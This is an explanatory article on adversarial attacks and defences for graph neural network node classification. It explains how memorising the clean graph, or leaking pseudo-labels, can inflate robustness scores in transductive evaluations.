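# Memorisation and genuine robustness in transductive graph node classification

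## Node classification, attacks on graphs and the two test settings

Node classification is the machine-learning task of assigning a category to each node of a network, such as a subject to each paper in a citation database or "fraudulent" or "genuine" to each account in a payment system. The usual tool is a graph neural network (GNN), a model that combines a node's own attributes with those of the nodes linked to it. Because the links influence the answer, someone who can add or delete a few of them can make the model misclassify nodes. Since 2018, researchers have published many such attacks and many defences against them. They usually judge a defence by how much accuracy the defended model keeps on an attacked graph. A model that keeps its accuracy may have learned to resist attacks, or it may only have memorised the answers it gave for those nodes before the attack. Both explanations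 are possible in the most common experimental set-up, because the model has the test nodes and their true links available during training.

### Graphs, features and partial labels

The most common dataset in this literature is Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers joined by 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes and has 1,433 numbers that record which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in it. These numbers form the feature matrix $X$, with one row per paper. The links form the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a row and a column for every paper. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if paper $i$ cites paper $j$ or $j$ cites $i$, and 0 otherwise. Together, $X$ and $A$ make up the graph $\mathcal{G}=(X,A)$.

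By design, only a small share of the $n$ nodes are labelled. The first $m$ have a known class $y_i$, and the model must predict the classes of the rest. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per class (140 in total for Cora), tuned hyperparameters on 500 more and measured accuracy on another 1,000.

### How one added edge changes a prediction

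Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the standard baseline. It works by message passing: in each layer, every node replaces its current vector of numbers with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors and its own. For node $i$ the rule is

$$h_i^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\;h_j^{(l)}W^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the node's vector at layer $l$, starting from its row of $X$. The set $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains node $i$ and its neighbours, and $d_i$ is the size of that set. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, which all nodes share. The non-linearity $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero; in the last layer, a softmax replaces it and gives class probabilities. With two layers, the usual depth, a node's prediction depends on everything within two links of it.

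The links carry a lot of information. On Cora, Kipf and Welling reached 81.5% accuracy with the GCN and 55.1% with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which classifies each node from its own features and ignores the links. Qimai Li, Zhichao Han and Xiao-Ming Wu found a similar gap in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), where a two-layer GCN reached about 80% and a two-layer network without the graph reached 56%.

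A model that relies this heavily on links is vulnerable to false ones, and a single false link can be enough to change a prediction. Suppose paper $i$ has one citation link, to paper $j$, and $j$ has no other. In a one-layer network with two classes, multiplying each paper's features by the network's weights gives a score that favours class A when positive and class B when negative. The score is +0.2 for $i$ and +0.4 for $j$. Both papers have $d=2$, so each score gets a weight of 1/2, and the total for $i$ is +0.3, which means class A. An attacker then links $i$ to a paper $k$ that has a score of −1 and one other neighbour. Both $i$ and $k$ now have $d=3$. The weights become 1/3 for $i$ itself, $1/\sqrt{6}\approx 0.41$ for $j$ and 1/3 for $k$, and the total falls to about −0.10. The prediction switches to class B, although the text of paper $i$ has not changed. If $i$ had started with twenty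 neighbours like $j$, the same false link would not have changed its class.

Trained models behave in the same way. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, picked 50 correctly classified test nodes at a time, chosen to mix well-connected with poorly connected nodes and confident with unconfident predictions, and gave the attacker a single edge change per target. On Cora, the strongest of their attacks flipped about 32% of the targets of an ordinary GCN. Even a crude baseline that chooses edges from node degrees and features, without any optimisation, flipped 13%. Nodes with few neighbours were the most vulnerable. (The 50 targets are not a random sample, so 32% is not an estimate for the whole graph.)

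### Transductive and inductive settings

*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016) distinguishes two settings for the classification task by which nodes the classifier must eventually label. In the transductive setting, it labels only nodes that were in the graph during training. The whole graph is available at that stage, including the features and edges of the test nodes, and only the test labels are missing. In the inductive setting, the test nodes and their edges are absent during training and are added at evaluation.

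Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the two goals as loss functions. Let $f_\theta(\mathcal{G})_i$ be the prediction for node $i$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell_{0/1}$ equal 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The transductive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)=\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{G})_i,\;y_i\big)$$

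This is a count of mistakes over a fixed list of nodes, in the very graph on which the model trained. The inductive loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\mathcal{G}',y')\sim\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G},y)}\Big[\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{G}')_i,\;y'_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}'$ is a larger graph grown from the training graph, $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of new nodes, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the process that generates them. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the ways the graph might have grown. Good performance on this loss requires a rule that works for unseen nodes, whereas a lookup table with one entry per test node could minimise the transductive loss. The formula also covers graphs whose existing nodes change over time and, with a small adjustment, entirely new test graphs.

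Experimenters cannot sample from the true $\mathcal{D}$ for a citation network, so they hide part of the graph they have. Gosch and colleagues remove the validation nodes and a test set of 10% of all nodes, train on the rest, and then put the removed nodes back for evaluation. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses nested graphs, with the training graph inside the validation graph and the validation graph inside the test graph.

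The choice of setting depends more on the experiment than on the model, though some methods can only be transductive. One variant of Yang and colleagues' system learns a separate vector for every node in the graph, so it has no vector for a new node. A GCN can be tested in either setting because its weights apply to any node with features and neighbours.

The transductive test became the default mostly because of the datasets. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are each a single citation graph, and their standard splits come from Yang and colleagues, who drew 20 labelled papers per class and 1,000 test papers at random and left the rest unlabelled. They trained their transductive methods on everything except the test labels. Kipf and Welling reused those splits and called their task transductive node classification. Researchers also had an incentive to use the transductive test, because unlabelled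 test data can help a model. On Cora, the transductive version of Yang and colleagues' system scored 75.7% against 61.2% for the inductive one, although the inductive version scored slightly higher on CiteSeer and PubMed.

The transductive setting is a reasonable test of ordinary accuracy. A library that wants to fill in missing subject labels in a fixed catalogue, for example, faces exactly this problem. Researchers studying robustness then adopted the same datasets and setting. Gosch and colleagues list eight papers on adversarial training for GNNs, published between 2019 and 2022, all of which use the transductive setting. They criticised this practice, but the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, from May 2026, still uses a transductive setting.

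### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's budget

An evasion attack changes the graph after training. The model has learned from the clean graph and its parameters stay fixed, but it makes predictions on the altered graph. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. In either case the attacker may add and delete edges, alter node features, or inject new nodes. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) treats injection as the more realistic threat, because an outsider can more easily create an account than edit someone else's. Most work on adversarial training concerns evasion by edge changes.

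An attacker with no limit could rewrite the graph, so every test has a budget. A global budget $\Delta$ caps the number of edge changes in the whole graph, and a local budget caps the number at each node. The set $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})$ contains every graph the attacker can reach from $\mathcal{G}$ within the budget.

Papers usually state the global budget as a percentage, but the percentages are not always comparable. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, use 5% of all edges in the graph, or about 270 edges on Cora. Gosch and colleagues use a percentage of half the summed degrees of the nodes under attack. If those nodes are a tenth of the graph and have typical degrees, a budget of "10%" allows changes to about 1% of the graph's edges, and the attacker can aim all of those changes at the attacked nodes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues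 use a percentage of all edges that touch an attacked node, a total that can be nearly twice the one Gosch and colleagues use.

Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly on the clean graph. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under an attack within the stated budget. For a transductive evasion test, the corresponding count of mistakes is

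$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta)=\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})}\;\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i,\;y_i\big)$$

The maximum represents the worst graph the attacker could choose. The attacker can always leave the graph unchanged, so worst-case robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

### How an attacker finds the edges

Finding that worst graph exactly is infeasible, because Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes and the attacker may flip any few hundred of them. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu and colleagues adapted to graph edges. They replace the yes-or-no decision to flip each pair of nodes with a number between 0 and 1, which makes the model's loss a smooth function of those numbers. The attack repeatedly moves the numbers along the gradient to increase the loss, then projects them back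 to the budget by subtracting the same constant from all of them and clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1, so that their sum is at most $\Delta$. At the end it treats each number as the probability of a flip, draws 20 random sets of discrete flips and keeps the most damaging set that respects the budget. PGD needs a lot of memory, since its use grows with the square of the number of nodes and reaches around 20 GB for PubMed's 19,717 nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reduces the memory needed with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on only a random block of node pairs at each step, keeps the promising ones and replaces the rest with new candidates. As *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes the procedure, the budget holds in expectation while the numbers are continuous, and the attack again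 returns the best of several discrete samples.

Xu and colleagues raised the error of a trained GCN on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0% by changing 5% of the edges. A simple heuristic that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them raised it only to 18.9%, so the choice of edges matters.

An attack's strength also depends on its loss function. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so an attack needs a smooth substitute. Geisler and colleagues found that attacks with cross-entropy, the obvious candidate, use much of their budget on nodes the model already misclassifies. Their replacement loss concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary and can double an attack's strength.

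A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because it measures the damage done by one attack and a better attack may do more. Akhondzadeh and colleagues searched for edge flips with a genetic algorithm instead of gradients, and accuracy fell on average by about 11% more than under the best earlier attack. Researchers therefore put most trust in adaptive attacks, which they design against the particular defence under test. Stronger attacks do not settle the question of memorisation, though, because even a perfect choice of edge flips cannot change the predictions of a model that ignores the edges and answers from stored information about particular nodes.

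### Adversarial training and self-training

Adversarial training is the defence at the centre of this subject. It trains the model on graphs that are under attack, in the hope that the model learns to withstand the attack. In the notation of Gosch and colleagues, the objective is

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i,\;y_i\big)$$

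The inner maximisation represents an attacker looking for the permitted graph with the highest loss $\ell$ on the labelled nodes, and the outer minimisation represents a trainer looking for the parameters that make this highest loss as low as possible. Neither problem can be solved exactly in practice, so training alternates between them. Each iteration starts from the clean graph, runs a short attack such as PGD against the current model, updates the parameters on the resulting graph, and then discards that graph. This takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues, who introduced optimisation-based adversarial training for GNNs, needed 1,000 training iterations with 20 attack steps each, compared with 200 iterations for ordinary training.

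With the attacker limited to 5% of the edges, their adversarial training appeared to work, cutting the GCN's error on the attacked Cora graph from 28.0% to 22.0% while its error on the clean graph stayed at about 18%.

That training recipe had a second ingredient, which is easy to overlook. With only 140 labels to learn from, researchers often enlarge the training set by self-training, a technique for which Gosch and colleagues cite the 2018 paper by Li, Han and Wu. It has two stages:

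1. Train a first model $f_{\theta'}$ in the ordinary way on the $m$ labelled nodes of the clean graph, and record its predictions for all the unlabelled nodes. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
2. Initialise a second model $f_\theta$ from scratch and train it on every node, with the true labels where they exist and the pseudo-labels everywhere else.

When adversarial training forms the second stage, the objective becomes

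$$\arg\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i,\;y_i\big)+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i,\;f_{\theta'}(\mathcal{G})_i\big)\Big\}$$

In the second sum, the model being trained receives the attacked graph $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}$, but its targets are pseudo-labels that the first model predicted from the clean graph $\mathcal{G}$. In the transductive setting, the nodes from $m+1$ to $n$ are the test nodes, so the second model trains on them. Their pseudo-labels are mostly right, since a GCN classifies about four in five Cora papers correctly. Information about the clean test nodes therefore leaks into training. The same procedure does not cause this leakage in an inductive experiment, because the unlabelled nodes that receive pseudo-labels are not the test nodes.

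### What changes between training and testing

Combining a transductive setting with an evasion attack makes for a peculiar test, even without pseudo-labels. The test nodes were present in training with the same features, and the model's parameters are fixed. Only the edges the attacker flipped are different. Gosch and colleagues point out that this is, strictly speaking, an inductive problem, since the graph changes after training, but one in which "the only change considered is adversarial".

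A defender who knows this can treat every change as hostile and ignore it. A model that stored a copy of the clean graph and used it to make predictions would be perfectly robust without losing any clean accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had noticed a version of the problem two years earlier in the KDD Cup 2020, a public competition where attackers injected new nodes into an academic graph. Because the setting was transductive, defenders could memorise the benign nodes and so identify the injected ones.

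In an inductive test, new papers arrive with both genuine citations and the attacker's false links. A model that rejects every unfamiliar edge therefore loses the genuine citations too, which add about 26 percentage points of accuracy on Cora.

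## Perfect robustness from a stored copy of the clean graph

Gosch and colleagues turned the idea of a stored clean graph into a formal construction. Their procedure $\mathcal{A}$ takes any GNN $f_\theta$ and returns a modified model $\tilde{f}_\theta$, which is the same GNN with a preprocessing step in front of it. The preprocessing step saves the clean graph $\mathcal{G}$ during training. At test time it discards whatever graph arrives and gives the GNN the saved one:

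$$\tilde{f}_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})=f_\theta(\mathcal{G})\quad\text{for every }\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})$$

The modified model is a wrapper that runs the original model on the saved clean graph, whatever graph it receives. This undoes all changes, including changes to node features, so the size of the attacker's budget makes no difference. The wrapper does not look for suspicious edges or even compare the incoming graph with the saved one. Its predictions never vary, so for Cora a list of 2,708 class labels could replace it.

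This crude method would do very well in published tests. A wrapper around Xu and colleagues' undefended GCN would have kept its error on Cora at 18.2% under their attack, compared with 22.0% with adversarial training. Even an attack that rewired the entire graph would not have raised the wrapped model's error.

### The two propositions

Gosch and colleagues state two results about the wrapper. For a model with parameters $\theta$, let $C(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)$ be the number of mistakes it makes on the clean graph and $R(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta)$ the number it makes under the worst permitted attack, both counted over the transductive test nodes. Let $\tilde{C}(\theta)$ and $\tilde{R}(\theta)$ be the same counts for the wrapped model.

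Proposition 1 is that, for an arbitrary GNN $f_\theta$,

$$C(\theta)=\tilde{C}(\theta)=\tilde{R}(\theta)$$

In words, adding the wrapper costs no clean accuracy, and an attack then costs no further accuracy. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the clean graph arrives at test time. The wrapper replaces it with an identical copy, so $\tilde{f}_\theta(\mathcal{G})=f_\theta(\mathcal{G})$. The two models make the same predictions and therefore the same number of mistakes, which gives the first equality.
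2. Suppose an attacked graph $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}$ arrives. The prediction for each test node $i$ is still $f_\theta(\mathcal{G})_i$. The attacker is therefore maximising a sum that has the same value for every permitted graph, and the maximum is that value:

$$\tilde{R}(\theta)=\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})}\;\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{G})_i,\;y_i\big)=C(\theta)$$

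This argument applies to any GNN, regardless of its training or accuracy. Even a GNN with random weights becomes perfectly robust, though its accuracy stays as poor as before.

Proposition 2 connects the wrapper to adversarial training. Ideally, adversarial training would find the parameters that minimise $R(\theta)$, but researchers can only approximate the solution. Suppose, however, that $\theta^*$ minimises the ordinary error $C(\theta)$, and that the clean graph is one of the graphs in $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})$. Then

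$$\tilde{R}(\theta^*)=\min_\theta\tilde{R}(\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta R(\theta)$$

The equality means that no other choice of parameters gives a better wrapped model. The inequality means that no unwrapped model of the same architecture does better under attack, however its developers trained it. The proof goes as follows:

1. The attacker may leave the graph unchanged, so the worst case contains at least as many mistakes as the clean case: $C(\theta)\le R(\theta)$ for every $\theta$.
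2. Because this holds for every $\theta$, it also holds for the minima: $\min_\theta C(\theta)\le\min_\theta R(\theta)$.
3. By Proposition 1, $\tilde{R}(\theta)=C(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. The two functions of $\theta$ are identical, so they have the same minimum, and $\theta^*$ attains it. This gives the equality in the proposition.
4. Replacing $\min_\theta C(\theta)$ in step 2 with $\min_\theta\tilde{R}(\theta)$ gives the inequality.

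Adversarial training therefore reduces to standard training. Adding a stored copy of the clean graph to the most accurate GNN gives an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem without simulating any attacks.

Proposition 1 holds for any model. Proposition 2 requires the clean graph to be in $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})$, which is a mild assumption because all the usual definitions of the attacker's options include doing nothing. It also requires $\theta^*$, which is a much stronger assumption. The count $C(\theta)$ is a sum over the test nodes, so $\theta^*$ is the model with the fewest test mistakes, and nobody can find that model, or check that they have found it, without the test labels. Real training instead minimises a smooth loss on the labelled nodes.

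Proposition 2 therefore describes an ideal, but real models fall short of it by a known amount. A GNN that makes ten more mistakes on the clean graph than the best possible GNN will, once wrapped, make exactly ten more under attack than the best possible wrapped GNN. Steps 1 and 3 give $\tilde{R}(\theta)\le R(\theta)$ for every $\theta$, so the wrapper never lowers a model's worst-case robust accuracy in a transductive evasion test.

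### A worked example

Suppose each node has a single score, and its class is the sign of the mean score over itself and its neighbours. This is roughly a one-layer GCN with equal weights and no trainable parameters.

Node $v$ has a score of 0.2, its two neighbours have 0.6 and 0.4, and its true class is positive. On the clean graph the mean is

$$\frac{0.2+0.6+0.4}{3}=0.4$$

and the prediction is correct. After training, an attacker links $v$ to two nodes with scores of −1. The mean becomes

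$$\frac{0.2+0.6+0.4-1-1}{5}=-0.16$$

and the prediction flips. The wrapper still uses the stored neighbourhood, gets 0.4 and answers correctly.

Suppose a new node $w$ joins the graph after training, with a score of −0.1, one genuine neighbour at 0.5 and a true class of positive. The mean is 0.2, so the averaging rule classifies $w$ correctly, but only because of the edge, since its own score has the wrong sign. If an attacker adds one neighbour at −1, the mean falls to −0.2 and the prediction flips. The wrapper has nothing stored for $w$. If it accepts the edges that arrive with $w$, it is as vulnerable as the plain rule. If it rejects every edge that it has not stored, only the score of −0.1 remains, and it misclassifies $w$ even without an attack. It could instead drop the neighbour at −1 for being so unlike $w$, which would work here, but that would be a general rule about edges that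 doesn't use the stored graph.

The wrapper can also fail on nodes it has stored. Suppose the nodes are accounts in a payment system, with positive meaning genuine and negative meaning fraudulent. The owner of $v$ sells the account to a fraudster, who starts trading with two fraudulent accounts that have scores of −1. The neighbourhood of $v$ is now the same as the one the attacker created earlier, so the mean is again −0.16, but this time negative is the right answer. The wrapper still returns "genuine" because its stored copy is out of date.

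No rule that uses only the graph can be right in both cases, because the graph is the same. A real defence has to account for the relative likelihood of an attack and a legitimate change. A transductive evasion test contains no legitimate changes, so it cannot measure how well a defence does this.

For this reason, Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to evasion matters most where the existing data can change naturally. If a graph is fixed, its owner can run the model once and store the predictions. Tampering with the edges afterwards doesn't change those predictions, because the owner doesn't need to run the model again.

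### Where the proof fails for new nodes

In the inductive setting, the attacker perturbs the grown graph $\mathcal{G}'$, and only mistakes on the new nodes $\mathcal{I}$ count. Let $M(f,\mathcal{H})$ be the number of new nodes that a model $f$ misclassifies when it receives a graph $\mathcal{H}$:

$$M(f,\mathcal{H})=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\ell_{0/1}\big(f(\mathcal{H})_i,\;y'_i\big)$$

At test time the model receives the perturbed graph $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}'$, so the robust loss is

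$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}^{ind}(f_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(\mathcal{G}',y')\sim\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G},y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}'\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G}')}M\big(f_\theta,\tilde{\mathcal{G}}'\big)\Big]$$

(The appendix by Gosch and colleagues has the unperturbed $\mathcal{G}'$ inside the classifier. This must be a slip, because the attacker's choice would then have no effect on the loss.)

The proof of Proposition 1 fails at its second step. For that step to carry over, the wrapper would have to satisfy $\tilde{f}_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}}')_i=f_\theta(\mathcal{G}')_i$ for every new node $i$ and every attacked graph $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}'$. It would therefore have to recover $\mathcal{G}'$, but it has saved only $\mathcal{G}$, which has no row for a new node and so yields no prediction for one.

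Like Proposition 1, Proposition 2 is no longer proved, although part of its proof still holds. The attacker can still leave $\mathcal{G}'$ unchanged, so the robust loss is at least as large as the clean loss for every grown graph, and therefore on average. But a model with a memory is no longer guaranteed to reach this lower bound.

Node $w$ is a counterexample to Proposition 1 here. The plain averaging rule makes no mistake on $w$ when the graph is clean. A wrapper that accepts new edges makes one mistake under attack, and a wrapper that rejects them makes one mistake without an attack. Either way, the three quantities in Proposition 1 are not equal.

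Gosch and colleagues attribute the failure to the expectation in the loss, which covers many possible versions of $\mathcal{G}'$. A memory filled before any of them exists cannot match them all. If the graph could grow in only one way and the developer knew it in advance, the wrapper could store that outcome and would be perfectly robust again. Experiments on Cora come close to this situation, since there is only one full Cora graph and anyone can download it. An inductive experiment must therefore keep the hidden nodes out of training to prevent this kind of memorisation.

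A model can still be perfectly robust to edge changes on new nodes if it ignores edges, as an MLP does. It then loses the accuracy that genuine edges would have added. The wrapper achieves the same robustness without losing accuracy, but only in the transductive setting.

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), a paper on attacks that add nodes, reached a similar conclusion a year before Gosch and colleagues. It argued from the definitions alone that the model has to be learned inductively, because an evasion attacker changes the test graph, which then no longer matches the training graph. In its experiments, the training graph contains only the training nodes and the edges among them.

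### Edges between two training nodes

A stored copy of the clean graph can still help when the test nodes are new, because a growing graph still contains the part the model trained on. For example, a partial wrapper can restore the stored adjacency matrix entry for every pair of training nodes and leave every pair that involves a new node unchanged.

In the example above, the partial wrapper would not protect $w$, whose prediction depends only on its own links. In a two-layer GCN, however, the prediction for a new node also depends on its neighbours' links, many of which connect two training nodes. An attacker can change the prediction by altering these links, and the partial wrapper can restore them.

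It is possible to state exactly how much this helps. Let $\mathcal{B}_{new}(\mathcal{G}')$ be the set of permitted graphs in which the attacker has changed only pairs that include a new node. The partial wrapper turns every attacked graph into a member of this set, because undoing some of the changes cannot break the budget. It leaves graphs already in the set as they are. Writing $\hat{f}_\theta$ for the partially wrapped model, and assuming that the old edges do not change for honest reasons,

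$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}'\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G}')}M\big(\hat{f}_\theta,\tilde{\mathcal{G}}'\big)=\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}'\in\mathcal{B}_{new}(\mathcal{G}')}M\big(f_\theta,\tilde{\mathcal{G}}'\big)$$

The right-hand side can be smaller than the unwrapped model's loss under the full attack, because the attacker has fewer options. Any such improvement comes from memory. The attacker can lose many options this way. If a tenth of Cora's nodes are new, about 81% of all node pairs consist of two old nodes.

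The simplest remedy is to bar the attacker from changing those pairs, so that every change in the test involves a new node. In their 2025 attack, Akhondzadeh and colleagues allow only edge flips with at least one end at a node under attack. They argue that changes within the training graph "can be easily reverted by memorization".

This restriction does not necessarily weaken the attack. On Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers, their genetic search with a 10% budget reduced accuracy to 48.3% without the restriction, and to 42.0% with a version of it that also stops the search from targeting nodes the model already misclassifies. The search space is so large that an attacker gains more by ignoring unpromising edges than it loses by giving up a few useful ones.

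Gosch and colleagues' attack searches over all pairs of nodes, so their inductive tests leave this loophole open in principle. An attack designed against the partial wrapper would soon stop using its budget on edges that the wrapper restores. But better optimisation does not close the loophole, because the equation above also applies to the strongest possible attacker.

Restoring old edges can be sensible in practice. The reference list of a published paper should not change, so a database operator who keeps a backup can detect and reverse any tampering. But a test of a GNN is misleading if it credits the GNN with robustness that comes from the backup.

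### If nobody would use the wrapper, why does it matter?

An obvious objection is that the wrapper is a trick. Nobody would deploy a graph model that ignores the graph it receives, and no published defence works that way.

The wrapper is useful as a check on the test, however. Take the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which comprises more than 453,000 experiments. Its evasion score is the share of initially correct predictions that an attack turns wrong, so the wrapper would score 0% on every dataset, against every attack and at every budget. With one edge change per target on Cora, the strongest attacks still flipped about 8% of the targets of GNNGuard, a purpose-built defence. The wrapper would therefore beat a serious defence while having no ability to resist an attack on a new node, and running more experiments of the same kind would not reveal this. (The benchmark's poisoning tests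 are different. There the model retrains on the attacked graph, so the wrapper would save the attacked graph and protect nothing.)

A high score in a transductive evasion test cannot rule out memorisation, because a complete memoriser gets the highest possible score. This does not show that any particular defence memorises. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that earlier defences fell short of perfect robustness, so those defences were not complete memorisers, though they may have been partial ones. An ordinary GCN also has no obvious place to store a copy of the graph, because all nodes share the same weights. Proposition 2 establishes that memorisation is an optimal solution, but not that training will find it. Gosch and colleagues went on to show empirically that some trained models do memorise.

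*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023), which Gosch and colleagues cite, had already pointed out a less artificial memoriser than the wrapper. One trains a GNN on the clean graph, records its predictions and then overfits an MLP to them. The MLP is a standard network with no special storage, and it can usually reach high accuracy on those same nodes. It passes no information along edges at test time, so an attacker elsewhere in the graph cannot change its prediction for a node. Scholten and colleagues concluded that a transductive evasion test leaves "no separate test data", and they moved their main experiments to held-out nodes.

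Some recent defences also repair the graph before a GNN uses it, as the wrapper does. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) and *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) both use diffusion models, which learn to reverse a gradual corruption of the data. The second learns the distribution of clean graphs and uses it to remove an attacker's changes. Such a method could learn general regularities, like which kinds of node tend to be linked, which would also help with new nodes. If it trains on the single graph that contains the test nodes, it could also learn that graph's particular edges and restore them, as the wrapper does. Both possibilities lead to a high transductive score, and only a test on new nodes would distinguish them.

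Researchers who know about this problem sometimes still use transductive tests. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) studies models that output a set of classes with a guaranteed chance of including the right one, even under attack. Its appendix repeats the point that a model can be perfectly robust by remembering the clean graph, and adds that many proposed defences exploit this flaw. The paper's own node-classification tests are nevertheless transductive, in line with earlier work, and the appendix says they should be read only as a comparison between methods. Even that comparison is reliable only if the methods have the same opportunity to memorise. The appendix describes the inductive setting as more realistic but leaves it to future work, because an attack on the test nodes would also disturb, through message passing, the nodes used to calibrate the guarantee.

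## How pseudo-labels let a trained model memorise the test nodes

The wrapper needs somewhere to store the clean graph, which an ordinary GNN lacks. But a GNN's thousands of weights can store labels for the test nodes if those labels appear during training. Self-training provides them as pseudo-labels, which come from a model that had access to the clean graph.

### The path of the leak

Gosch and colleagues traced this leak on Cora and similar graphs. They keep only the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 papers, and draw 20 papers from each of the seven classes for training and another 20 for validation. This gives 140 training papers and 140 validation papers, and leaves 2,205 for the test set. The first model in self-training therefore uses the true citations to pseudo-label all 2,345 validation and test papers.

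While the second model trains on these targets, a new attack changes the edges before almost every update, for up to 3,000 updates. Each paper's word features and pseudo-label never change. The test papers' features also stay the same when the attacker changes the edges again after training, so the second model can output a paper's pseudo-label from its features without using the edges.

About 94% of the pseudo-labels belong to test papers. Pseudo-labels are the first model's guesses, so the true test labels do not leak, and a second model that recalls every pseudo-label repeats the first model's mistakes. Its robust accuracy then equals the first model's clean accuracy, whatever the attacker does to the edges.

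The training objective rewards this behaviour. Let $g$ be a model that ignores edges and let $\hat{y}_i$ be the pseudo-label of node $i$. The prediction $g(x_i)$ is the same for every attacked graph, so the maximum over attacks disappears and the objective becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(g(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\big(g(x_i),\,\hat{y}_i\big)$$

If $g$ fits every pair of features and target, the loss is about as low as it can go, at any budget. Memorisation is therefore a near-optimal solution to the problem the computer is actually solving. Unlike the ideal model in Proposition 2, it requires only the pseudo-labels, not the test labels.

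Even a small network can memorise the pairs. An MLP with 64 hidden units, the size Gosch and colleagues use inside their best model, has about 92,000 weights on Cora and only 2,485 pairs to fit.

Without pseudo-labels, only the first sum remains. A model can still minimise it by ignoring the edges and fitting the 140 labelled papers, but it then has not memorised any labels for the test papers. An MLP trained on so few labels classifies fewer than 60% of Cora's test papers correctly. Ignoring the edges therefore lowers test accuracy a lot without pseudo-labels, but may not lower it at all when they are used.

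### Four ways to train the same network

The adversarial training of Xu and colleagues, which had appeared to protect a GCN on Cora, was the obvious place to look for the leak. Their 2019 paper doesn't describe pseudo-labels as part of the defence, but its training loss is a sum over every node in the graph, and only 140 of Cora's nodes had labels. The other nodes needed targets from some other source, which Gosch and colleagues identify as self-training. *When Does Self-Supervision Help Graph Convolutional Networks?* (2020) also uses pseudo-labels in adversarial training, combining the true labels with a loss for recovering the pseudo-labels of unlabelled nodes.

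To test the two parts of the defence separately, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on transductive Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training alone, with self-training alone, and with both. Adversarial training used PGD attacks with a budget of 10% of the edges.

Self-training alone gave most of the improvement in robust accuracy. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could leave the GCN less robust than normal training did. Self-training was also the main cause of the robustness when the comparison was repeated on Cora with other architectures, at training budgets of 10% and 5%, and on CiteSeer at 10%.

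Gosch and colleagues found it surprising that adversarial training could hurt. The objective above suggests a possible reason. Adversarial training pushes a model to rely less on edges and more on features, and with 140 labels the features alone are a poor guide. (This is a conjecture, and a GCN can only go part of the way, since it has no means of switching its edges off.)

The comparison shows that most of the gain credited to adversarial training came from self-training. It is less clear how much of self-training's contribution is leakage. Gosch and colleagues treat all of it as leakage, but self-training also gives the model many more examples to learn from, which could improve its general rule for classifying papers. Their inductive experiments partly support this explanation, because self-training also raised robust accuracy there, where the pseudo-labels do not belong to test nodes.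 The four-way comparison can't separate the two causes, because both are present whenever self-training is used.

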